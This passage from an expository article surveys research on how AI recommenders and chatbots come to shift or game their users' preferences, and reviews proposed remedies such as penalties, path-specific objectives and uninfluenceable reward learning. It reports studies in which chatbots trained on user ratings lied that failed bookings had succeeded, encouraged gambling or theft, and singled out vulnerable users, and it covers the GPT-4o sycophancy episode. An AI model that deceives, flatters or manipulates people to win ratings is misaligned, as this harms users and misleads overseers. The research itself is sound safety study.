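A designer who knew this table could choose a horizon of 5 or 16, but a real system can influence people in many ways, each with its own table. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. They also point out that a longer horizon could make it worthwhile for a system to encourage addictive use, a strategy that a system planning only one step ahead could not discover.

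It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It looks short-sighted because it makes only one choice at a time, but its prediction covers everything the user watches afterwards, which also depends on the site's later recommendations. Engineers then retrain the predictor on sessions shaped by the site's own choices. The predictions improve for the current policy, and the site uses them to make choices with better predicted results. Those choices shape the next round of data. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real predictions may not be accurate enough and that sites also filter and rearrange their recommendations. Still, the period that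 such a system's target measures is a better guide to its horizon than the number of choices it makes at once.

### Would a trained system find the policy?

An influence incentive is a property of an objective, and training may never find the objective's best policy. If Bob's system showed him conspiracy content once and then stopped, it would score −100 twice in a row, because the changed Bob dislikes being left alone. Over three steps, the system would do better than by doing nothing only if it showed the content every time. A system that chose at random between its two actions would show the content all three times in one of every eight attempts, on average. If influencing someone took 20 particular actions in a row, choosing at random between two actions at each step would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts.

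Reinforcement learning searches more efficiently than this, especially when small early rewards guide the search. But it should find influence that raises reward immediately more easily than influence that first requires a long period of lower reward. Developers also train some recommender systems on simulated users. If the simulated users' preferences never change, a system cannot learn from them how to change a real person's.

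In an earlier workshop abstract, Carroll and colleagues claimed that agents trained with current techniques "will systematically attempt to shift our future preferences". In the later conference paper, they say only that these techniques may reward such influence. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The paper's examples prove that an objective can reward such influence, but they don't show whether the recommender systems now in use discover ways to exert harmful long-term influence, which has to be tested with experiments on trained systems.

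Yet it would be risky to rely on training to miss the highest-scoring policies. Engineers work to make training find policies that score higher, and if the highest-scoring ones change the user, better training is more likely to find them.

Carroll and colleagues define "incentive" more broadly than earlier researchers did, so that it covers changes to people that are side effects as well as changes the system aims for. Under their definition, a system rewarded only for acting at random has an influence incentive if its random recommendations happen to change people's tastes. They chose this definition because a system can change people substantially even when its designers hid from it, during training, any benefit of doing so.

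### Are Bob's rewards fair?

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result in Bob's case. If the scores are right, turning him into a conspiracy theorist gives him nine good steps and only one bad one. If the change were terrible for him, the original Bob should have given it a much lower score.

To make the ten-step plan a bad one, the original Bob would have to rate the first showing at less than −800. But if he can lower his score to change the outcome, the conspiracy theorist can raise his own from 100 to 200, and the original Bob would have to respond again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the adjustments never settle. They also note that philosophers and economists dispute whether one can add up well-being over time, or compare the scores of a person's earlier and later selves. The scores in their example are ones a learning method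 might plausibly get by asking Bob in each state. They therefore illustrate what could go wrong, but don't show how often people's real scores follow this pattern.

### What counts as doing nothing?

The definition of influence also requires a policy of doing nothing, which few real systems have. A video site has to show something, and a chatbot that never answers is useless. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have used for social media, including a chronological feed, random recommendations, a different recommender system and no platform at all. Whether a site counts as having influenced its users can depend on which baseline is used.

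Their clickbait example has this problem too. They treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranked stories by readers' votes would show it by default, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the baseline instead, a site that showed ordinary news would count as influencing its readers, because it would stop them from becoming disillusioned.

Influence is also hard to measure in a system already in use, like X's feed, because the result depends on when the baseline starts. Suppose the system has permanently turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an auditor then compares its future policies with doing nothing from today. Bob will have the same preferences either way, so the auditor would find no influence, even though the system had already changed his preferences.

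Carroll and colleagues concede that the baseline is hard to define in practice but argue that it remains useful for theoretical analysis. Where it is especially hard to define, they recommend more caution about influence. This reply is reasonable as far as the mechanism is concerned, because over ten steps the conspiracy content earns 800 and leaving Bob alone earns 100, whichever policy the auditor chooses as the baseline. But the objection is more serious for anyone who wants to measure the influence or penalise a system for it, because calculating the penalty requires an actual baseline.

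### The same numbers with a personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues use the same mathematics in a second example, where influence looks more appealing than it does in Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is exercising and energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Maximizing real-time reward favors nudging Diana for the same reason that it favors showing Bob conspiracy content, but many people would approve of the nudge.

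If the same incentive can produce a good result, an influence incentive is not a defect in itself. Carroll and colleagues agree, noting that people may use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot precisely because they want it to change them. They conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right behaviour. Suppose the right policy is to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A rule that considers only the states, actions, transitions and rewards would treat them identically, and so be wrong about one of them. Even nudging Diana may be wrong, since she may have good reasons to want to rest.

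An obvious objection is that the description leaves out why each person changed. Bob may have changed because the content misled him, while Diana changed because exercise gave her energy, and a fuller model could include that difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could get people to state everything relevant and then turn it into rewards, especially for a system whose recommendations might influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and choice of political party.

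## Has training on user feedback produced this, and can it be trained out?

An influence incentive matters in practice only if training produces a system that acts on it. Researchers have looked for this mostly in simulations, because training a system to manipulate real people would be unethical. Simulations also let researchers read each simulated person's preferences directly instead of inferring them from choices.

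### Learners that were meant to ignore the future

A news site that wants to predict its readers' clicks can improve its predictions or make its readers more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, they examined whether a learner would exploit such changes even when its designers had tried to prevent this by making it optimize only for immediate reward.

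Their simplest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Learner cooperates now | Learner defects now |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperated last time | 0 | +0.5 |
| It defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move, but it reduces the reward on the next move by a full point. A learner that ignores the future should therefore always defect. Cooperating resembles influencing a user because the learner gives up some reward now to be in an easier position later.

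Ordinary learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. Population-based training was then added, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often ended up cooperating, although none of them took future reward into account. Replacement favours learners that are scoring well at the time, and a learner scores better if it cooperated on the previous move. A company that repeatedly keeps the best-performing version of its recommender is doing something similar.

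Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much each action is worth, sometimes cooperated without any such selection, failing the test in 10 of 30 runs. But the researchers had first given it an artificial memory of defecting with a poor result and started it in the position that follows cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The 10 failures therefore show that a supposedly short-sighted learner can act on a long-term incentive, but not how often one would.

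Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers become more interested in whatever topic the site puts at the top, and they visit more often if they like what they see. With population-based training, the site's predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60%, recommenders trained this way caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it, so greater accuracy alone doesn't explain the added drift.

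In this simulation, readers' preferences change because the researchers wrote a rule that seeing a topic always makes them like it more. The researchers describe the environment as extremely crude. The simulation shows that a change in the training method can increase preference shift if people respond to exposure in this way, but it doesn't test whether real readers do.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

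Language models have many more ways to influence people than a site that picks headlines. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, to please simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

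They tried this in four kinds of conversation.

| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book something, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Claim that the booking went through, or discourage the user from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
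| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy-like chat, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot described this as borrowing against her future winnings and advised her on hiding it.

The simulated users rewarded all this behaviour, so a chatbot trained on their ratings could be expected to learn it eventually. The booking tool also failed every time, and users who took the harmful action in the advice conversations always had a good experience of it. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. They were surprised by how quickly the harmful behaviour appeared. It took only a few rounds, even though the chatbot behaved well at first in nearly all the conversations and could discover better-rated replies only by chance. Google's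 Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Most people who ask a therapist about their gambling would not give a thumbs-up for encouragement to gamble. So the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a vulnerable group of users who rated encouragement highly and another group who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Treating the two groups differently was also how it could get the highest total rating.

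The users' profiles described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. When the profiles instead said only that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart even faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was vulnerable from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

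Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users and the original model.

This result also complicates value learning, because a system that adapts to each person's preferences has to notice differences between people, and the same ability lets it find the people whose ratings are easiest to win by harming them.

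The simulated ratings may not match those of real people. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small group of users rates this way. That is plausible, but the chatbot would also need cues that identify those users as reliably as the cues in the simulation did.

### A gamed rating or a changed preference?

None of this shows that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted. A traveller who hears that her flight is booked gives a thumbs-up because she wants to fly and believes she will. She still wants to fly when she gets to the airport and finds she has no seat.

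For this reason, Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming". They reserve the older term "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects on people, such as changes in their preferences or values. The advice conversations come closest to tampering, because the user chooses something she might otherwise have refused. But the chatbot gets her to choose it largely by hiding the risks, which changes her beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that the mathematics could describe these cases either way, as it can when θ covers a person's whole cognitive state.

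If a system has gamed a user's rating, a designer can get a better answer by asking the user again later, once she knows what happened. This may not work if the system has changed her preference, because she may sincerely give the same rating again.

These conversations lasted one or two turns, which is probably too short for gradual changes in preference. With up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbot was not noticeably more harmful. So the experiment provides no evidence about influence that takes months.

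### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after that experiment, OpenAI trained a chatbot partly on real users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

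The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the company made several changes at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. The episode also shows that a feedback problem can get through a large developer's checks. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

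As far as anyone knows, this too was a gamed rating, but nobody measured whether ChatGPT users wanted different things after three days of flattery. Users noticed the problem quickly because the model flattered nearly everyone. An update that flattered only 2% of them might have lasted much longer.

### Do real users reward flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people as well as how they rate it. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated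 its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

A man who has quarrelled with his brother and no longer intends to apologise has changed in a way that the traveller with the false booking has not. This is the best evidence so far that the behaviour users reward can also change what they intend to do. But it doesn't show that their preferences have changed. The man may want to get on with his brother as much as before, but now judge that his brother should apologise first, which is a change in moral judgement. The researchers also asked him straight after the conversation, so he may feel differently within days.

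In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort people's beliefs, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or get them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users' ratings were more often positive for conversations with at least moderate potential for this kind of harm than for conversations in general.

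The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened, for example when a user regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Approval then fell below the usual level for distorted value judgements and actions. That suggests a gamed rating, since a user whose values had really changed would have less to regret. But people who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well, perhaps because they hadn't yet found out that the beliefs were false. Only a minority of users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual, so these comparisons are weak evidence at best.

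Together, these studies make it likely that training on raw user ratings would reward some influence that people would not want if they understood it. They don't show that any deployed system has learned to reshape its users' preferences to earn better ratings.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful chatbot behaviour, such as encouraging gambling, by adding examples of good behaviour from two public safety datasets to the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly declined. The chatbot's scores on standard tests did improve, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the added examples had worked.

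They also used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from borderline conversations that had passed the filter. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped it from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, such as by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed many of these cases, although the researchers had shown it the hidden error messages and told it that concealing an error was deceptive.

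A filter removes only the forms of influence it detects, so training still rewards the others. Filtering should therefore work better against blunt manipulation than against subtle manipulation, which users are also least likely to notice.

### Penalising the shift itself

A designer could instead measure how far a system moves people's preferences and subtract that from its reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out a way to do this before a recommender goes live.

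They first train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates each person's current preferences, and a fixed formula, similar to Bradley-Terry, turns these into the probability of each choice. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they have it recommend something to a simulated person, use the network to predict the response, add both to the person's history, and repeat.

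Each item that a person chooses then gets three scores, which the researchers add together:

- its value by the preferences the person holds at the time
- its value by the preferences the person started with
- its value by the preferences the person would have developed under a recommender that picks at random.

Suppose that after two months of promotion, a lentil stew is worth 9 to Maria by her current preferences, 2 by her original ones and 3 by those she would have had with a random menu. Without the promotion, she would be eating fish curry, worth 7, 7 and 6 by the same three measures. An app that counts only current preferences scores higher by promoting the stew, with 9 rather than 7. If it adds all three values, promoting the stew lowers its score from 20 to 14.

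The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. The table gives the results for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning.

| Score by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender left people with items that they would also have valued under their original preferences. Engagement, shown in the first row, fell by about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, but it might matter more to a company that sells advertising. The gains in the other two rows are less impressive than they look because the training rewarded those scores directly.

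A harder test gave the designer only the network's predictions about people, and the results were mixed. A penalised recommender trained entirely on the network's simulated users did nearly as well with the "true" ones. But the network overestimated the unpenalised recommender trained in the same way. Measured by the preferences people would have had under a random recommender, its predicted score was 1.48 and its real score was −1.83. The network still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so its predictions were good enough to choose between them, but not to judge whether either is safe.

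The penalty also depends on what the designer treats as an acceptable change. Scoring by original preferences discourages nearly all change, including changes people are glad of. For example, every nudge from Diana's AI trainer counts as a loss if it is scored by the preferences she has when she is tired. Comparing against a random recommender allows for some natural development, but a feed of random videos also influences people, and nobody would choose to have one. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe changes will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

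### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty on change gives the system a reason to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues point out that giving it no reason to change them is different, and often better, because a good argument should be able to change someone's mind.

The researchers themselves tried rotating the learners among many copies of the same environment, so that if one learner gives something up to make its users more predictable, another gets the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the simulated news site, rotation had no noticeable effect on drift when combined with population-based training. The researchers had doubted that it would suit that setting, because the copies become different over time and the best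 recommendations in one may be wrong for another.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the system's objective instead. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The system chooses its actions as if those actions had no effect on the delicate parts.

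Suppose the delicate state Z would be Z_a after an action a, and Z_ā after a default action ā. If U is the total reward, an ordinary system picks the action a that maximises the expected value of U(a, Z_a). A system with a path-specific objective maximises the expected value of U(a, Z_ā) instead, which counts the effects of a through other routes but not its effects through Z.

In their example, a robot is fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path next to a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. The path-specific robot values each plan as if the person will still be on the path whatever it does. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short path, and its objective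 gives it no reason to help them out.

For Maria's app, the delicate part would be her tastes. The app would evaluate showing the stew first as if doing so had no effect on how much she likes stew. It could still promote the stew because she already likes it or because it arrives hotter than the curry, but not to make her like it more.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the same simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. Interests drifted more slowly than with the ordinary objective, and the predictions were about as accurate. Interests still drifted because readers in the simulation come to like whatever they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them their favourite topic strengthens their interest in it, even though its objective doesn't reward this. Random recommendations also caused some drift. Rotating the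 learners, the earlier remedy, reduced drift at first but led to more in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

So the method is safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions. Filter-bubble experiments by Liu and colleagues give this some support. Their recommender followed a fixed rule and had no incentive to change anyone's opinions, and it barely changed them, at least within one sitting. Maria's liking for stew may be less stable, since people often grow fond of what they eat every week.

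Beyond a single step, a designer cannot learn from experiments alone what a reward would have been if an action had affected it through some routes and not others. The designer also needs a simulator of the people involved or further assumptions about them, and a simulator would have to be accurate about preferences that nobody can observe.

### A reward that the system can only discover

The third remedy is to change the learning process itself. If a system learns its reward function while acting on it, its actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that a learning process could meet to prevent this.

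A learning process is unriggable if the system's expected reward function is the same whatever policy it follows. In symbols, where h is a complete history of actions and observations and π is the policy, the sum over all h of

P(h | π) × E[R | h]

does not depend on π, and this has to hold from every point in the interaction onwards.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system can discover but not alter. If μ stands for a possible environment, then

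P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The system's actions affect h, and therefore how much it learns about the environment μ, but not P(R | μ), the probability that R is the right reward given that environment.

The researchers illustrate both conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child will score 10 as a banker who wants to be a banker, but only 1 as a doctor who wants to be a doctor.

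| What the child knows beforehand | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable |

In the first case, the child can pick the easier goal by asking the mother. In the second, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot make either career more likely. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, which no fact about the world had settled beforehand. In the third, asking either parent only reveals what they had already agreed on.

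Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point when its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the goal will be for white to win, so the learning process is unriggable. But the program will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

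A riggable learner may also avoid finding out what people want. In one of the researchers' simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but a learner that hasn't asked treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. If it goes straight for the banker's money, its expected reward is half of 10, minus a small cost for moving, or 4.9. If it asks, it can get at most 1. It therefore learns not to ask, and ends up with −0.1 by the correct reward function. A riggable version of Maria's app would likewise have an incentive not to ask her whether she still eats fish.

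Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. A system told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it in the envelope. The system could instead be told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on. It could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

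### What if there is nothing to discover?

This solution needs a fact about the person that the system cannot alter. Such a fact may exist for some of Maria's preferences. If she would have stopped eating animals after talking to her sister, with or without the app, then "what Maria would want if she had never installed the app" includes that change. The app cannot observe this directly, but there is a fact for it to discover.

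Other preferences form through the interaction. Suppose a woman who has never written music learns to compose with an AI tool, and after a year she has firm views about which of two harmonies is better. Without the tool, she would have had no opinion. If the tool is supposed to serve the preferences she would have had without it, there is no basis for choosing between the harmonies, even though the choice now matters to her.

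Someone then has to choose a substitute, such as the preferences she held before the tool arrived. The system cannot change the past, so a safely stored record of those preferences would be a target it could not influence. Farquhar and colleagues describe an earlier proposal of this kind, in which the designer learns a model of a person's preferences, freezes it, and then uses it to reward the system. But the record is safe from the system's influence only because no new evidence can change it, including evidence that she has changed her mind for good reasons of her own.

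The career simulations also depend on such a choice, because the researchers decided that the mother's answer was the correct one. That is why the uninfluenceable learner does better than the ordinary one when the parents might disagree, with an expected reward of 5.0 compared with 2.45. If the researchers had chosen the father's answer, the ordinary learner would have been right to ask him, since he was closer. The system provably cannot tamper with the chosen standard, but people still have to decide which standard to use.

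Keeping the learning target fixed also makes a system less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the system can influence the people who modify it. To avoid this, designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking someone a question. Many people would regard the ability to correct a system later as a safety feature, and it isn't obvious that they should give it up to keep the target fixed.

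### Following preferences as they drift

A designer who doesn't want to freeze preferences can let the learner follow them as they change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts a common method for training language models on comparisons so that older comparisons count for less. It lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula change over time and multiplies each comparison's weight by a constant below 1 for every step of its age. In tests on data with simulated drift, this worked better than methods that ignore time, and it did about as well as those methods when preferences stayed the same.

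Giving older comparisons less weight would help with the woman who chose answer A over B in 90 of 100 comparisons in the spring but 10 of 100 in the autumn. A standard reward model treats her as indifferent. If a spring comparison counts for a tenth as much as an autumn one, A has a weighted total of 9 + 10 = 19 and B has 1 + 90 = 91. The best-fitting reward gap is then the natural logarithm of 91/19, or about 1.6 in favour of B, which is much closer to her autumn gap of 2.2 than to indifference.

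The calculation would be the same whether she had changed her mind after talking to friends or because the system had spent the summer promoting B. In the second case, giving less weight to old data makes the problem worse, because the learner more quickly adopts a preference it has just produced. Only about 9% of its evidence now dates from before the promotion, compared with half under equal weights.

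## When one person's preferences change, which should count?

A learner that gives old comparisons less weight favors the person's latest preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where that is not obviously right. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would follow her earlier preference and helping would follow her latest one, and Alice sincerely asked for both.

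More data about Alice would not settle this, since neither request was a slip. *Moral Change or Noise?* raises the same problem about the kidney decisions, and leaves open whether an AI system should follow someone's earlier or later moral preferences if they have really changed.

The assistant can also affect which Alice it ends up serving. If soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied in the long run than urging her to eat well, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction will learn to soothe her. The final Alice is content and approves of what the assistant did, even if the original Alice would have been horrified.

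### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could give such a system. In the table, r_θ(t) is the score the person would give to step t if they were in cognitive state θ. The person starts in state θ_0, is in θ_t at step t, and ends in θ_H. Except in the last row, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

| Objective | Formula | Idea behind it | Main failure |
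|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r_θt(t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | Σ_t r_θH(t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r_θ0(t) | A system that ignores later preferences has no reason to change them | Can lock people in, or make them miserable |
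| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ given π_noop) × r_θ(t) | People should judge by the preferences they would have had without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives no credit for helping people grow |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r_θt(t), subject to P(ξ^θ given π) = P(ξ^θ given π_noop) | The system may please people but not change them | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | r_θt(t), for the next step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | Some influence pays off at once |
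| Privileged reward | Σ_t r_θ*(t) | One state, θ*, gives the right judgement | Someone has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | Find an efficient π with EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ | No possible self should lose by the system's existence | Often permits only inaction |

Optimising real-time reward turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and optimising myopic reward favoured clickbait. The other objectives fail in less familiar ways.

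### Serving the person as they were at the start

Using the initial reward seems like the cautious choice. A designer learns what someone wants at the start, and the system serves those preferences from then on, even if they later change.

Suppose, though, that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. He would recover if the system left him alone. But his current preferences favour conspiracy content at every step, so the system keeps showing it and he never recovers. If he did return to his original preferences, the system would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again, even though he would now object.

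Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They borrow the term from writers who worry that advanced AI could fix the values of whole societies, and apply it to one person whom a system keeps in an unnatural state. A therapy chatbot could do this to a client who starts out endorsing unhealthy thoughts and would otherwise have come to question them. The kitchen robot from *Overcooked* could do it to a partner who starts out liking only plates. Putting one onion in a pot would leave her halfway towards liking only onions. That would lower the score by her original preferences, so the robot has a reason to stop her from touching an onion, even when the team would benefit if she did.

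Relearning the reward function every month may not help. If the system has shown Bob conspiracy content for the whole month, he will express the same preferences at the end as at the start. The new reward function will match the old one, and a designer could easily mistake the match for evidence that the old one was correct.

### The would-be poet

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he has done nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step at −10.

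An assistant with the initial-reward objective still encourages Derek to be a poet, even after he comes to hate poetry. Suppose Derek originally would give 10 to each step as a poet and 0 to each step of his present life. Over 100 steps, the assistant earns 1,000 by his original preferences. By the preferences he holds at each step, it earns 10 for the first step and −10 for each of the other 99, a total of −980. If he hated poetry a hundred times as much, the assistant would do the same, because his new scores never enter its objective. The paper therefore says that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad when judged by real-time reward.

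In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues work out what happens if the system replans at each step using the person's current preferences. It stops pushing Derek once he is unhappy, but it keeps showing Bob conspiracy content if he already believes in it. Frequent relearning can therefore correct changes that the changed person objects to, but not changes that he has come to like. Even Derek may not be safe for long, because if being left alone revives his ambition, the assistant will start encouraging him again.

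In another example, which the researchers admit is somewhat implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and rates this shortfall at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. By his original preferences, this improves his situation from −1 to 0. But once he is anxious, he rates his situation at −5, because he worries more and still misses his target.

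### Judging from the end

Final reward is attractive because most people can think of something they resented at the time and were later glad of. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a similar standard, "reflective endorsement", which is how far a person supports the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at the end. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on when the end comes, and mentions requiring endorsement over a longer window as an alternative.

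Final reward gives a system more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. Under real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracy content earns more reward than leaving him alone only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Under final reward, planning one step ahead is enough, because the content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who looks back and gives that step a reward of 100. The original Bob would have given 10 to being left alone.

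In Derek's case, the best policy under final reward encourages him to write poetry until the last step and then leaves him alone. He is unhappy for nearly the whole time, but his final verdict is favourable, presumably because his old ambition then returns and he is pleased to have been a poet. A window would make this outcome harder to produce, because Derek would have to remain satisfied for longer. It would not protect Bob, who approves for as long as the system keeps showing him the content.

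Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF can resemble final reward, because people compare two chatbot answers after reading them, when any flattery or confident tone has already affected them. They concede that this stretches the idea of preference change, since the reader's opinion of an answer may be all that has changed.

### What the objectives recommend

The paper works out the best policy under each objective for several examples. The results for four of them are below. In each, the person starts with their original preferences, and the system plans several steps ahead except under myopic reward.

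| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy content | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge to exercise |
| Final | Show conspiracy content | Encourage until the last step | News | Nudge to exercise |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural-shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
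| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

The table omits privileged reward because its recommendation depends on which state the designer privileges.

Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the standard change as the person's preferences would have changed without the assistant. It doesn't prevent lock-in for Derek because, without the assistant, he would have kept wanting to be a poet. The assistant therefore judges his life by an ambition he no longer has.

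Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, Derek into an unhappy poet and the reader into a cynic, because under them the system takes no action in any of the four cases. In the clickbait example, showing news counts as inaction. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change in how a person's preferences develop, so it rules out a tutor that makes a pupil fond of algebra as well as a system that makes Bob a conspiracy theorist.

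### Acting only when every self agrees

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal, and it does allow some influence. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

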